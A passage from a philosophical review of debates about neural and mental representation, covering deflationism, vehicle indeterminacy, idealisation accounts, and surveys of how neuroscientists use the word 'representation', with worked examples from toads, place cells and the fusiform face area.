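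In the comments on Egan's summary, a reader objected that content comes first, because theorists start from an ability, such as recognising prey, that they already describe in terms of content. Egan agrees that theorists start this way, but denies that the explanation must also be in terms of content.

Egan's account has more trouble with theories that so far describe little except contents. Michael Rescorla argues that contents are essential to Bayesian theories of perception, because these theories sort perceptual states by what they estimate, such as the shape of an object. Egan replies that the theories don't yet specify internal structures and processes, so they aren't committed to representations in her sense, which require vehicles. She allows that a more developed theory might need contents. But if content is a placeholder in an unfinished theory and usually a gloss in a finished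 one, we need to know what evidence would show that a theory does need it.

### Where one vehicle ends and another begins

If contents are optional, Egan needs another way to tell whether two states are the same vehicle. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* questions whether she has one. Its example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. Oscar, on Earth, thinks about water, while his physical double on Twin Earth thinks about the other liquid. Egan says in her book that both are in the same inner state, which we describe with different contents, much as 212 °F and 100 °C describe the same temperature. The review objects that the two temperature readings pick out the same property, but the two liquids are different substances. This objection seems to misread the analogy, in which the temperature corresponds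 to the inner state, not to the liquid.

It is harder to say what makes two patterns of firing the same state. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that realists about vehicles have to show that the same vehicle turns up at different times, in different brains and with different tools, but that we have no principled way to show this. Suppose a neuron fires 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds after some dots appear, and on the next trial it fires at 10, 35, 60 and 85 milliseconds. The vehicle is the same on both trials if it is the number of spikes in 100 milliseconds, but not if it is the number in the first 50, which drops from four to two. The precise timing might matter too.

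The disagreement about vehicles is wider for memory. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace lists molecules, synapses and groups of neurons as rival candidates.

In practice, neuroscientists ignore some of the variation, for instance by smoothing the spikes or averaging over many electrodes, until two patterns count as the same. Mace thinks this is reasonable science but weak support for realism, because the researchers might remove details that the brain uses or group together patterns that it treats as different.

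Burnston describes an experiment in which even the number of vehicles is unclear. Mante and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys dots that varied in both colour and direction of motion. A cue told the monkeys which of the two to judge, and they answered by moving their eyes. Most of the cells that the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to more than one of these things. An imaginary pair of cells shows how such a mixture can still keep colour and motion apart:

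| Dots | Cell 1 (spikes per second) | Cell 2 (spikes per second) | Sum | Cell 1 minus cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Left, green | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| Right, red | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Right, green | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

When cell 1 fires at 20 spikes per second, the dots might be green and moving left or red and moving right. Neither cell by itself stands for a colour or a direction, but we can work out the direction from the sum of their firing rates and the colour from the difference.

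Mante and colleagues looked for combinations of this kind in the whole population, after reducing its activity to 12 dimensions. Colour and motion both affected the activity whichever one the monkey had to judge, but only the relevant one consistently pushed the activity towards a particular choice. Shea takes this to show two vehicles, one for the cue and another that varies with both colour and motion. Burnston thinks any such division is arbitrary, and asks why we shouldn't count three vehicles, or only one. The population-wide patterns that Burnston counts as vehicles can overlap. They are distinct because colour, motion and the cue each affect how the activity develops in a different way.

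Sometimes a proposed vehicle turns out not to be one. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing between rewards, seemed to represent the value of whatever a monkey chose. Burnston reports that Hunt and colleagues found that this correlation explained nothing further once they accounted for how quickly activity built up in the whole population. Activity built up faster when the options were more valuable, so the apparent value signal was probably a by-product of that buildup.

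Such findings count against the idea that the brain is made of separate parts with one content each, but Egan requires only that vehicles have causal powers. If a third neuron received equal input from the two cells in the example, it would respond to their sum, and the sum would be a real cause. If nothing in the brain responded to the sum, it would exist only in the researchers' analysis. One could also test whether the timing of a neuron's spikes has causal power by changing the timing without changing the number of spikes, and seeing whether the animal behaves differently.

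Mace replies that our present methods for manipulating the brain are too imprecise to determine exactly which properties have the causal powers. This imprecision is a good reason to doubt claims about particular vehicles, but it limits what we can know about them, not whether they exist. For contents, however, even a perfect experiment on the toad might not show whether the firing means "food" or "worm-like", because both readings fit the same causes and effects.

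### Whether the view is stable

Ramsey argues that deflationist views either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's view to become either realism or a pragmatism about both vehicles and contents, like that of Rosa Cao or Mazviita Chirimuuta. Egan replies that she has independent reasons for her realism about vehicles and pragmatism about contents. Experiments could settle different things about vehicles than about contents, which supports her. She can admit that we choose how finely to describe a vehicle and still hold that causal facts make some descriptions better than others.

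Eliminativism is closer to Egan's view. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta quotes Egan's book as saying that representation and content will eventually "drop out of the account" if science explains our abilities. Chirimuuta takes this to mean that Egan would give up our everyday picture of ourselves if she had to choose. Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that we don't have to choose. She had earlier told Neander that attributing content will remain essential as long as we see ourselves as rational creatures who solve problems and sometimes make mistakes. So she is an eliminativist about contents in the theory proper, but not about vehicles or the way scientists talk.

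Neander raises a more serious problem. If contents depend on what researchers aim to explain, they depend on mental states that have contents of their own. Egan replied at the time that her account covered only the contents that cognitive scientists assign, not the real nature of mental content. That reply is harder to give now that her book extends the account to everyday psychology.

Egan can still say that a researcher's aim is a real causal state, which would guide the research however anyone described it. But the aim can support assigning the content "worm-like" rather than "food" only if it is an aim to explain one thing and not another. If what the researcher aims to explain is definite only relative to somebody else's purposes, the same question arises about those purposes. Egan needs either a way to stop this regress or an argument that it is harmless.

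There is also pressure towards realism, because Egan's theory proper already includes what the toad's cells respond to, how they control its behaviour and whether it gets fed. These facts don't depend on anyone's explanatory purposes, since a toad that snaps at cardboard stays hungry whatever we are trying to explain. Realists can use them to define a rough accuracy condition, and the toad case gives them no reason to want a more exact one. Egan can answer that realists depend on explanatory purposes too. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a set of replies to reviewers, Shea reports her charge that his realist theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element. Burnston gives an example that supports her, in which Shea defends one way of dividing the prefrontal cortex into vehicles on the ground that lumping them together would be "less explanatory". Shea's point might only be about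 how best to describe causes that exist anyway, which is how Egan defends her own vehicles. A realist could try to defend rough contents in the same way.

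## Representation as an idealisation or simplification

A scientist who says that a toad's cells mean "food" may be describing something real but making it seem neater than it is. Scientists often simplify like this, either by abstraction, which leaves something out, or by idealisation, which adds an assumption they know to be false.

Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, points out that the word "lawn" leaves out the differences between the grasses and the other plants that grow among them. This is abstraction, and what we say about the lawn can still be true. The standard example of idealisation is an ideal gas, whose molecules have no size. Real molecules have a size, but it often hardly matters. At room temperature and normal pressure, 28 grams of nitrogen fill about 24 litres, of which the molecules take up only about 0.04 litres. If you squeezed the same gas into a tenth of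 a litre, the molecules would take up about 40% of the space, and you could no longer ignore their size.

A realist can believe all of an abstract description, because a description can be incomplete and still true. An idealised description is partly false, so the realist has to say which parts to believe and why the false parts make so little difference. This is easy for the ideal gas model. Molecules exist, and although the model falsely assumes that they have no size, their size matters little when they are far apart. For neural representations, philosophers disagree about which parts of the description are true and which are false.

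### Coelho Mollo: a model that partly fits

Coelho Mollo (2020), in *Deflationary Realism*, argues that scientists who talk about representations in the brain are extending a model from its original home, which is people's use of public representations such as maps. (His view is distinct from Egan's deflationism, despite the name.) The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We explain some successful behaviour by the use of public representations. A tourist reaches the station because she follows an accurate map.
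2. Animals show similar patterns of behaviour. A rat, for instance, reaches food that it can't see.
3. So scientists have reason to try the same kind of explanation on the rat, with something in its brain in place of the map.
4. The model fits the brain only partly, and the mismatches are idealisations.
5. Where the model does fit, it captures real features of how the rat finds its way.

A street map has a maker, a reader and symbols with fairly exact meanings. On this view, we shouldn't expect the brain to match it in all these respects. Coelho Mollo therefore thinks that philosophers have worried too much about exactly what a neural state means and where one vehicle ends and the next begins. The difficulty of choosing between "food" and "worm-like" as the meaning of the toad's neural state would not threaten realism, because neural states may lack the exact meanings that map symbols have.

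It is less clear what Coelho Mollo's realism is about. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, he calls the model "a partially distorted and simplified picture of the causal features" behind the behaviour. Chirimuuta takes this to mean that the real relations are causal, and that the model only depicts them as relations of meaning. If so, he is close to Egan, who also accepts the causal relations and denies that they determine contents. The remaining difference is that Egan puts contents in a gloss outside the theory, while Coelho Mollo thinks a model that includes them is approximately right about the brain. He then needs to say how closely a model must fit the brain, since almost anything resembles a map in some respect.

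### Kirchhoff: a term with no counterpart

Michael Kirchhoff makes the same comparison to idealised models but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s: The Idealized Mind*, a blog post about his 2025 book, he argues that "mental representation" and "computation" are idealised terms that, like "ideal gas", have no counterpart in reality. He also argues that cognitive science is compatible with scientific realism, which he defines as the view that science can reasonably aim at true or approximately true descriptions.

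According to Penguin's page on *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Kirchhoff thinks it is a mistake to approach neural representation through realism, fictionalism or eliminativism, even though saying that nothing in the brain corresponds to the term sounds like eliminativism. This fits his view, which Drayson explains in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, that idealisations neither represent nor misrepresent but serve another purpose, such as isolating one cause from the others.

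Kirchhoff and Coelho Mollo disagree about this premise. Both accept scientific realism, and both think that neural representations belong to an idealised model. Coelho Mollo thinks that the model can describe the brain inaccurately and still be about it, as a child's drawing can be a poor likeness of a real house. If Kirchhoff is right, "neural representation" doesn't describe anything in the brain, even inaccurately.

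Kirchhoff adopts the premise to protect scientific realism. He reasons that if idealisations misrepresent the world, then science is full of falsehoods, and it becomes hard to say that we learn from it what the world is like. Drayson doubts that realism needs this protection. Realists need only hold that theories give us knowledge of a world independent of our minds, and false assumptions can help us get it. She also asks how scientists could use a model to reason about a gas if the model did not represent the gas in some way. And if sentences about neural representations can't be true or false, it is unclear what anyone understands by them. Kirchhoff suggests that such talk signals that we don't mean what we say. Drayson answers that we must understand a sentence as literally false before we can look for another meaning in it, which is how fictionalists treat such sentences.

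Her objections to the premise are strong, and one of Kirchhoff's own examples provides another. Marr's theory of vision uses a mathematical function to find sharp changes in light, and this function treats an image as continuous and infinitely large. Kirchhoff says that no population of neurons or physical computer can compute it. He thinks it is useful to treat neurons *as if* they computed the function and misleading to say that they do. But a computer can closely approximate the function on a grid of pixels. The natural conclusion is that the function describes the computer approximately, as Coelho Mollo would say.

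Kirchhoff also has an argument about the brain that doesn't depend on the premise. He thinks neuroscientists observe firing that varies with some feature of the world and then conclude that the firing represents that feature. This step, which he calls a "semantification idealization", turns a statistical relation into a relation of meaning. In a comment on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that physicists know what friction is before they set it to zero, whereas nobody can say what neural representation is before we idealise it. Kirchhoff agreed that the cases differ, and answered that without the idealisation we find no representation of any kind.

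That answer assumes that the brain has nothing beyond covariation that could give rise to content. Defenders of teleosemantics deny this, so Kirchhoff needs an argument against them, and general facts about idealisation don't provide one.

### Chirimuuta: skipping the causal chain

Chirimuuta argues that saying a cell represents something gives neuroscientists a reason to ignore most of a causal chain.

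Suppose a cell in the fusiform face area fires when a face appears. Just before it fires, neighbouring neurons release chemicals that push its voltage over a threshold. A cell biologist can trace the causes backwards one at a time, trying to leave no gaps. Chirimuuta calls this policy the proximality principle. It works well in much of biology, but she thinks it does not suit someone who wants to know how the brain helps an animal deal with its surroundings. The chain soon becomes too complicated to follow, and its details differ from one brain to another. The policy also gives no reason to care more about the face than about the light or the retina.

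Critics of representation often suggest saying only that neural firing correlates with faces, or that faces trigger it. Chirimuuta replies that activity in the retina and at every later stage also correlates with the firing and triggers it. Representation can link two things without regard to what lies between them. A portrait represents a face however the painter made it, and a picture can represent a face that never existed. Treating the firing like a portrait lets researchers concentrate on the face and set aside the stages in between.

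In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's two explanations of why a warbler flies south. One is that hormones make the bird leave on a particular day. The other is that there is food at its destination, which explains why the habit evolved without describing anything that happened inside the bird's ancestors.

Physicists also skip steps when they relate the tides to the moon, but they don't say that the sea represents the moon. Chirimuuta explains the difference by adding that the brain's relation to distant things is robust. In one experiment, subjects steered a cursor with activity in their motor cortex. When researchers altered the connection so that the cursor went the wrong way, the activity changed until the movements were accurate again. The sea does not adjust in this way to regain its old height when a wall is built on the beach.

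Woodward's account of causation raises a harder objection, because it doesn't require a cause to be close to its effect. A neuroscientist who accepts this account can say that faces cause the firing, and leave out the intermediate causes without mentioning representation. Chirimuuta answers that a claim about remote causes invites a deeper explanation in terms of nearer ones, whereas cognitive neuroscientists treat the relation between the face and the firing as basic. This answer is not very convincing, because neuroscientists do try to find out how cells come to respond to faces, and Chirimuuta herself calls the distant object the most relevant *cause* of the firing. Talk of representation is a convenient way to leave out the intermediate causes, but probably not the only way.

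### Whether one can leave existence open

Chirimuuta does not say whether neural representations exist. Fictionalists and Egan also want to keep talking about representations, but she thinks they commit to too much by denying that brain states have contents of their own. She wants neuroscientists to be able to justify their vocabulary by how it helps their research, without waiting for philosophers to agree on a theory of content. She is similarly cautious about William Bechtel's argument for realism about place cells, which is that the brain is a control system and a control system needs representations of what it controls. Chirimuuta replies that engineers developed control theory for machines, so the brain may only resemble a control system.

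In *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, Coelho Mollo argues that his opponent's own evidence supports realism. She grants that representations are fruitful posits, that they appear in successful explanations, and that they may be basic to cognitive neuroscience. Scientific realists normally take this sort of success as a reason for belief. He also doubts that simplification is the main point of representational talk, and treats it as at most a welcome side effect. Cognitive neuroscientists want to explain how an animal's behaviour depends on things around it, and tracing every step from the face to the cell would explain something else.

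The example of the tides strengthens his argument. Chirimuuta explains why the word suits the brain and not the sea by pointing to a difference in how the two respond to disturbance, and this difference does not depend on how anyone talks. But being robust is not the same as having content. A thermostat is also robust, since it restores the temperature when someone opens a window. Her evidence supports realism about a robust, goal-directed relation between brain and world, but she would need a further argument to show that this relation makes brain states accurate or mistaken.

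Chirimuuta wrote in her reply to Coelho Mollo, "At heart, I am a realist!", but Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* places her much closer to constructivism than to standard scientific realism. In the same reply, Chirimuuta said that she mainly resists the idea that neuroscientists must justify their terms by fitting them into a supposedly more fundamental science, and that she would be happier to treat representational relations as basic. Coelho Mollo answered that theories of content no longer aim at that kind of reduction, since they draw on learning and development as well as evolution.

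Other critics doubt that Chirimuuta can stay neutral. She holds that we learn about the brain by interacting with it and with simplified models of it. According to Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues object that "interaction" is a causal notion, and that causes either depend on our minds or do not. Drayson argues in the same symposium that practical goals may shape how scientists arrive at a claim, but that this doesn't stop the claim from being knowledge of how the brain is.

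### Cao: what the notion is for

Rosa Cao thinks that we should ask what we want the notion of representation for in a given context. The slides of a 2022 talk, Cao's *What are representations for?*, distinguish four things that people call representations:

- A person's thoughts and experiences.
- Patterns of neural activity that vary with something a researcher is interested in.
- Anything that plays a certain role, such as carrying information for a user.
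- A scheme that assigns physical states to a whole class of contents, as Roman numerals do for numbers.

The two senses of "representation" have different uses. Neuroscience tries to explain people's thoughts and experiences, whereas "representation" in the sense of a pattern of activity is only a name for complicated physical events. A burst of firing can be a representation in this sense without carrying information for any user. In a 2025 podcast from The Transmitter, Cao said that neuroscientists may keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as they don't switch from one meaning to the other and pretend to have explained something.

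What counts as represented depends on a researcher's tools as well as their interests. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its output contains information about which object is in view, but a simple weighted-sum decoder can extract this only after further processing. So the retina represents the object only if we allow a powerful enough decoder. What counts as represented also depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, is useless to a rat looking for food but useful to one looking for a place to climb out.

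Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, defends the related view that to represent something is to have the function of tracking it, but that a state's function depends on which ability of the system we are trying to explain.

None of this makes representation arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen a task and a decoder, whether the activity passes the test is a matter of fact. Mace also lists Cao among those who explain a state's representational role by what it causes, and Cao insists in the slides that not every useful biological process involves representations. A realist can accept that scientists' interests determine which questions they ask. The realist's independence claim is threatened only if there is no good reason, apart from those interests, to prefer one task or decoder to another.

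### A place cell that responds to lemon

Place cells often respond to more than place. For example, a cell might fire at 20 spikes per second when a rat is in the north corner of a box that smells of lemon, at 8 in the same corner without the smell, and at 1 everywhere else. The claim that this cell fires more in the corner than elsewhere is an abstraction, because it is true but leaves out the smell, whereas the claim that the cell responds only to place is an idealisation, because it is false. The claim that the cell represents the north corner could be either, depending on whether a cell that represents the corner can also respond to other things.

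Coelho Mollo can treat the cell's response to lemon as one way the cell differs from a dot on a map, since a dot doesn't change with the smell of the room. The claim that the cell represents the corner is still roughly right if the cell's link with that corner helps to explain how the rat finds its way. If the rat used the cell only to detect lemon, the map would be the wrong model.

Kirchhoff holds that the cell's firing varies with place and smell, and that there is no further fact about what the firing means. On his view, researchers may model the cell as a dot on a map if they don't attribute meaning to it. This removes the puzzle, but he still has to explain why a map would predict the rat's route better than the same map with its places scrambled. The explanation is presumably how the cells' activity relates to the layout of the box, and Coelho Mollo can say that this relation is the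 part of the model that fits.

Chirimuuta's account can allow a researcher who studies navigation to relate a cell's firing directly to the corner, and one who studies smell to relate it directly to the lemon. Each leaves out the steps in between, and neither has to decide what the cell really represents. Robustness offers some guidance, because if a cell keeps firing in the corner when individual cues disappear, its firing depends on the place rather than on any one cue. But a claim about what one cell represents may hold for only some recording sessions. Chirimuuta cites recordings from mice in which place cells kept their preferred locations, but only 15–25% of the cells active on one day were active in the next session.

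Cao's approach draws attention to the decoder. A decoder that reports only whether the cell is firing above 5 spikes per second will detect the corner but not the lemon. One with a cut-off of 15 will detect only the combination of corner and lemon. Two researchers could reasonably choose different cut-offs and disagree about what the cell represents. But the rat's brain has its own cut-offs. If the cells that receive this signal respond in the same way to any rate above 5, the rat can use it to recognise the corner but not to detect the lemon, whichever cut-off the researchers chose. Researchers could test this by making the place cell fire at 8 and then at 20 spikes per second and recording from the cells that receive its signals. The result would give them a reason, independent of anyone's interests, to prefer one decoder, though Kirchhoff could still describe the cut-off as one more cause.

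## What scientists mean by "representation" and whether it must be settled

Two neuroscientists who disagree about whether a place cell represents a corner may disagree about the cell itself or only about what "represents" means. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers to judge short descriptions of brain activity to find out how researchers apply the word.

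### Six ways to describe a response to faces

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 survey invitations, mainly to researchers at American universities, though university servers blocked many of the invitations. They also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. 736 people completed the survey. Favela and Machery then excluded anyone who was not a graduate student or a researcher with a doctorate, who could not say what the study was about, or who gave the same numerical answer throughout. They also excluded the 52 people who called themselves cognitive scientists because there were so few. Judging from the reported statistics, about 520 people remained, roughly 180 neuroscientists, 160 psychologists and 180 philosophers.

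Each participant read about four imaginary experiments in random order. In one of them, for example, people looked at pictures of faces and houses while researchers measured activity in the fusiform face area (FFA). Participants then rated six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The statements described the activity in three kinds of terms:

- Causal: it responds to the faces, or processes them.
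- Informational: it carries information about the faces.
- Intentional: it represents the faces, identifies them, or is about them.

The wording of the statements explained about 20% of the variation in answers in each of the first three experiments, although the researchers had predicted that scientists would treat all six wordings alike. The participants' discipline explained 0.3% or less. Neuroscientists and psychologists generally accepted the causal and informational statements. Their average answer to the intentional ones was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around that average rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

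The experiments also tested whether particular features of the activity affected the answers:

| What the descriptions said | Result |
|---|---|
| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responds to faces | No significant difference |
| An area responds either only to faces or to both faces and houses | More agreement overall when it responds only to faces. For "represents" alone, the difference was clear among psychologists (p < 0.001) but not among neuroscientists (p = 0.059) |
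| An area's activity either merely correlates with faces or also plays a part in a larger network | A very small difference overall, and no detectable one for "represents" |
| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that this was an error, and philosophers were less inclined to deny it |

The result for neuroscientists in the second row is borderline (0.059), so it is not evidence that they think specificity is irrelevant. The analysis also seems, from the statistics, to have treated each person's six answers as independent, which can make small differences between groups look more reliable than they are. The differences between wordings are too large for this to matter much.

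Towards the end of the survey, a large majority in every discipline answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?" Someone can consistently answer yes and still hesitate about the FFA. In a comment on Favela and Machery's 2024 summary, *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, Inman Harvey pointed out that the question is ambiguous. One person might say yes because representations explain cognition, and another because they are part of what a theory of cognition has to explain.

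### What the survey can show

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, because researchers are unsure what makes brain activity a representation. They also call the concept confused, because researchers seem not to distinguish representations from natural signs such as tree rings, which carry information but can't be wrong.

They worry that this leads to disputes nobody can settle. For instance, when people think about the meaning of a word, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active. Some researchers consider this activity part of the concept's representation, while others call it a side effect. Without a clearer notion of representation, it is hard to say what evidence would show which view is right.

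The article considers reforming the concept or eliminating it from science, and favors neither. In their summary, Favela and Machery doubt that either would work, because philosophers' definitions have had little influence on neuroscientists and the word is so common that it would be hard to give up. They therefore add the option of living with an imprecise concept, as biologists do with "gene", since a vague word can help different fields communicate.

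The evidence that the concept of representation is unclear is stronger than the evidence that it is confused. Someone who is unsure whether a brain area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresents a house. Another reader of the summary suggested that scientists might want to know much more about an area before calling its response a mistake. One of the authors replied that they could not rule this out with their data.

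None of the four experiments varied whether changing the activity would change behaviour. A neuroscientist could therefore be unsure whether the FFA activity in these descriptions is a representation and still be confident that MT represents motion, because stimulating MT changes a monkey's choices. Thomson and Piccinini's criteria for representation include guiding behaviour, so the survey is only weak evidence against their claim that neuroscientists already agree about signals that meet those criteria.

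The survey also can't establish whether neural representations exist. Uncertainty about how to apply a word is compatible with realism, eliminativism and everything in between. Even if every participant had strongly agreed that the FFA represents faces, a fictionalist could have said that the participants were speaking within a fiction. The results matter more to philosophers who defend a theory of content by saying that it captures what neuroscientists mean, because there may be no precise meaning to capture.

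### Whether an unclear concept needs repair

In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Ben Baker hopes to reform the concept of representation. Baker takes the results to show that scientists mostly care about the causes and effects of brain activity, not about whether it could be mistaken. If neuroscience needs nothing more, Baker thinks neuroscientists should drop the word "representation", which has distracting associations with art and politics. But Baker expects psychology and neuroscience to need more, because they have to explain people's mistakes and fantasies. Researchers could then reserve the word for cases in which evolution, development or learning gives brain activity a standard of correctness.

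Baker also points out that the survey did not properly test whether scientists care about such a standard. The experiment on networks described what an area contributes to a larger system, whereas teleosemantics is about what the area is for. Participants may have blurred the two, since a large and well-studied network probably evolved to do something useful. Baker suggests comparing activity in a small process found in one species with activity in a large process that evolved long ago. If scientists were more willing to say "represents" in the second case, this would suggest that biological purpose matters to them. Baker would also have added "detects" to the list of wordings, which might have shown whether scientists distinguish detectors from representations, as Ramsey does.

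In a *Commentary* on the survey (2023), Richmond argues that a concept can be useful without sorting things into categories. He gives the example of researchers who study disinformation as if it were a virus. They know it isn't one, but the comparison lets them borrow models of how infections spread. Asking them whether a false news story "is a virus" would reveal nothing about how the concept helps them. Richmond adds in a footnote that scientists may be unusually cautious when philosophers ask the questions, because they know philosophers can be particular about definitions.

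Richmond's *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) proposes a different kind of study, in which researchers change the concept people use and measure how this affects their reasoning. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo did something similar with the concept of function. She described a simple system to some people in terms of its mechanism and to others in terms of its function, then asked what caused what. The first group seemed to think of a cause as something that transmits an influence to its effect, and the second as something without which the effect would not have happened. Researchers could likewise ask some neuroscientists to treat a set of recordings as a map and others to treat it as a changing physical system, and see which group better predicts new data.

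Richmond is right that an unclear category can still be part of a useful way of thinking. He somewhat overstates what Favela and Machery conclude, since their summary allows for keeping the concept as it is. The virus example also differs from neuroscience, because researchers know that disinformation is not literally a virus, while many neuroscientists seem to mean it literally when they say that MT represents motion. If they are wrong, the concept may still be useful, but they have a false belief about the brain.

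Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that the ambiguity is unavoidable for now. Scientists use the concept to look for explanations of abilities such as memory and perception, but they don't yet know which properties of the brain will appear in those explanations. Neurons in the retina, for example, respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why you may see spots of light when you press on your closed eye. Scientists say that these neurons represent light because their response to light is the one that helps to explain vision. In other parts of the brain, they may not yet know which response matters. This is a good reason not to demand a definition yet. A reader objected that further recordings can't settle what a state means, because meaning is not a causal property. But this assumes that no theory of content based on causes and functions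 can succeed, which is the point in dispute.

### Information, usability and use

Another possibility is that the word has several legitimate meanings. Baker and colleagues, who include Ben Baker, Richmond and Cao, distinguish three levels at which researchers think about representation:

- Level 1, information: a state represents anything on which it statistically depends.
- Level 2, usability: a state represents something if it contains information that would help with a task, or has a format that the system could use, or both.
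- Level 3, use: a state represents something only if it actually affects later processing or behaviour in the relevant way.

Whereas Pohl and colleagues' four dimensions are things to measure about a neural response, these levels are different ideas of what a representation is.

A state can count as a representation at Level 1 but not at Level 3. Suppose a monkey has to report the overall direction of a field of dots. Most drift left, but a small cluster in one corner drifts upward, and some activity in the monkey's brain tracks this cluster. The activity represents upward motion at Level 1. It also represents it at Level 2 if a simple decoder can extract the direction, because information about parts of the field could help the monkey judge the whole. But if changing this activity makes no difference to the monkey's choice or to anything else its brain does, the activity isn't a representation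 at Level 3.

The authors don't think Level 3 is the best level for every purpose. Suppose someone has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it. The stored sounds don't yet help them respond to speakers, so they may not count as representations at Level 3, but they could become useful as the person learns. Level 2 is better suited to studying how that happens. It also allows for states that represent imagined routes, which need not carry information about where the animal is now.

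These levels might explain some of the hesitation in the survey. If you know only that the FFA responds to faces, you can agree that it represents them at Level 1, but you can't tell whether it does so at Level 3. If each researcher always used the same level, we would expect the answers to form separate clusters, but they did not, so it seems more likely that many researchers move between levels.

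An informal poll suggests the same. At a 2024 conference, the authors asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The answers varied, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they think at. The visitors were a small, self-selected group, but some apparently suspect that the brain uses a state when their published evidence shows only that the state carries information.

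Baker and colleagues conclude that it is usually pointless to ask which of these things is *really* representation. Such a question can matter when something important depends on the answer, such as how we should treat an animal that may be in pain. But in neuroscience, each notion serves a different kind of research, and scientists can use one without showing that the others are wrong. We can still ask whether the brain really has the structure that a theory attributes to it. For instance, whether the activity that tracks the cluster affects the monkey's choice doesn't depend on what we call that activity.

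This removes disputes that are only about words, but not the dispute over whether contents are independent of interpretation. A realist can still claim, without using the word "representation", that some states are accurate or mistaken regardless of which task a researcher has chosen to study. The paper accepts that even at Level 3, conclusions about content depend on hypotheses about the system's goals. A realist will want to know whether those hypotheses can be correct independently of anyone's interests, as Shea thinks they can. The paper also acknowledges that some philosophers use representation to explain what makes something a mind, which may require more than any of the three levels provides.

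### Using the environment to model the brain

Richmond thinks philosophers should ask what the notion of representation does for science before asking what representation is. They usually assume that representational explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define that property.

His own answer is that the notion lets scientists use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. Suppose a mouse searching for food walks 30 cm east and then 40 cm north. Home is now 30 cm west and 40 cm south, or √(30² + 40²) = 50 cm in a straight line. If the mouse reliably runs straight back, this relation between the outward path and the way home describes what its brain achieves. A researcher might then propose that the brain keeps running totals of how far the mouse has gone east and north, and reverses them to get home. Saying that certain cells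 represent the distance east specifies which part of the model their activity should match.

Misrepresentation also has a role on this account. Researchers use the relation between real objects and their categories as a model of what the brain does. When people see a face in an electrical socket, their brains depart from that model. Calling this a misrepresentation marks it as an exception, which researchers may ignore, or study if it reveals something about how face recognition works. They don't need to decide whether a perfect imitation of a face would also count as a misrepresentation.

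Richmond calls this approach methodological nominalism. It neither affirms nor denies that there is a property of being a representation, but holds that we don't need to define one to understand scientists' explanations. He gives the example of an ecologist who explains a change in fish populations by a decline in the number of trees. The explanation can be true even though biologists have no neat definition of "fish" or "tree". Richmond therefore regards himself as a realist about the brain states that scientists call representations and about the causal claims scientists make. Unlike a fictionalist, he doesn't think scientists need to pretend that those states have a special property.

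This account helpfully explains how representational language guides research, but it supports only part of realism. Egan could accept the same brain states and causal claims while denying that the states have contents of their own. Richmond also acknowledges that fitting a model is not enough for representation, since otherwise everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. He says environmental models are more likely to fit the brain when evolution has shaped it to deal with the environment. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that this history helps determine what the brain represents. Richmond has shown that scientists can often leave aside the question of what determines content, but he hasn't shown that it has no answer.

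### Why Hochstein thinks we can't set existence aside

Hochstein doubts that anyone can separate these questions as neatly as Richmond suggests. He distinguishes two projects. Methodological naturalists let successful science determine what exists, so they accept representations if the best theories need them. Ontological naturalists also want to know how physical causes and biological history could produce a state with content. Hochstein argues that each project depends on the other.

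Ontological naturalists need to know which cases their theory should explain. Scientists describe neurons, plants and immune systems in representational terms, and philosophers dismiss some of these descriptions as metaphors. A theory that has to cover plants will look very different from one that covers only brains. Hochstein thinks we need successful science to help us choose the cases, because introspection can't do it alone. Someone looking at a tree may at first report only a tree, and start to notice an experience *of* a tree after learning to think in those terms.

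Methodological naturalists, in turn, need some idea of what they are looking for before they can say whether an experiment has succeeded. Researchers can predict and influence the activity of place cells, but philosophers describe this success in different ways:

- Bechtel thinks that the researchers are discovering the contents of the cells.
- Egan treats the contents as a gloss on the mechanism.
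- Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto suggest that when place cells fire before a movement, their firing may be part of the action rather than a representation of a route.

Hochstein concludes that neither project can independently support the other. If we begin with O'Keefe's theory, its success seems to show that there is a literal map in the brain, but if we begin with Tolman's, the same success seems to show only that the map is a useful metaphor. In each case, we assumed the conclusion at the start. Hochstein thinks a scientific account of representation is still possible, but harder to give than either side assumes.

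Hochstein is right that scientists begin with assumptions about what could exist, but these assumptions don't guarantee the result. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky might have found no cells that fired in particular places. Hochstein also exaggerates how much the interpretations affect which experiments are worth doing. He says Egan would have no reason to do experiments to find out a place cell's content. But in practice, these experiments change an animal's surroundings and record how the cell's firing changes, and Egan needs the same information because what a cell responds to is part of her theory proper.

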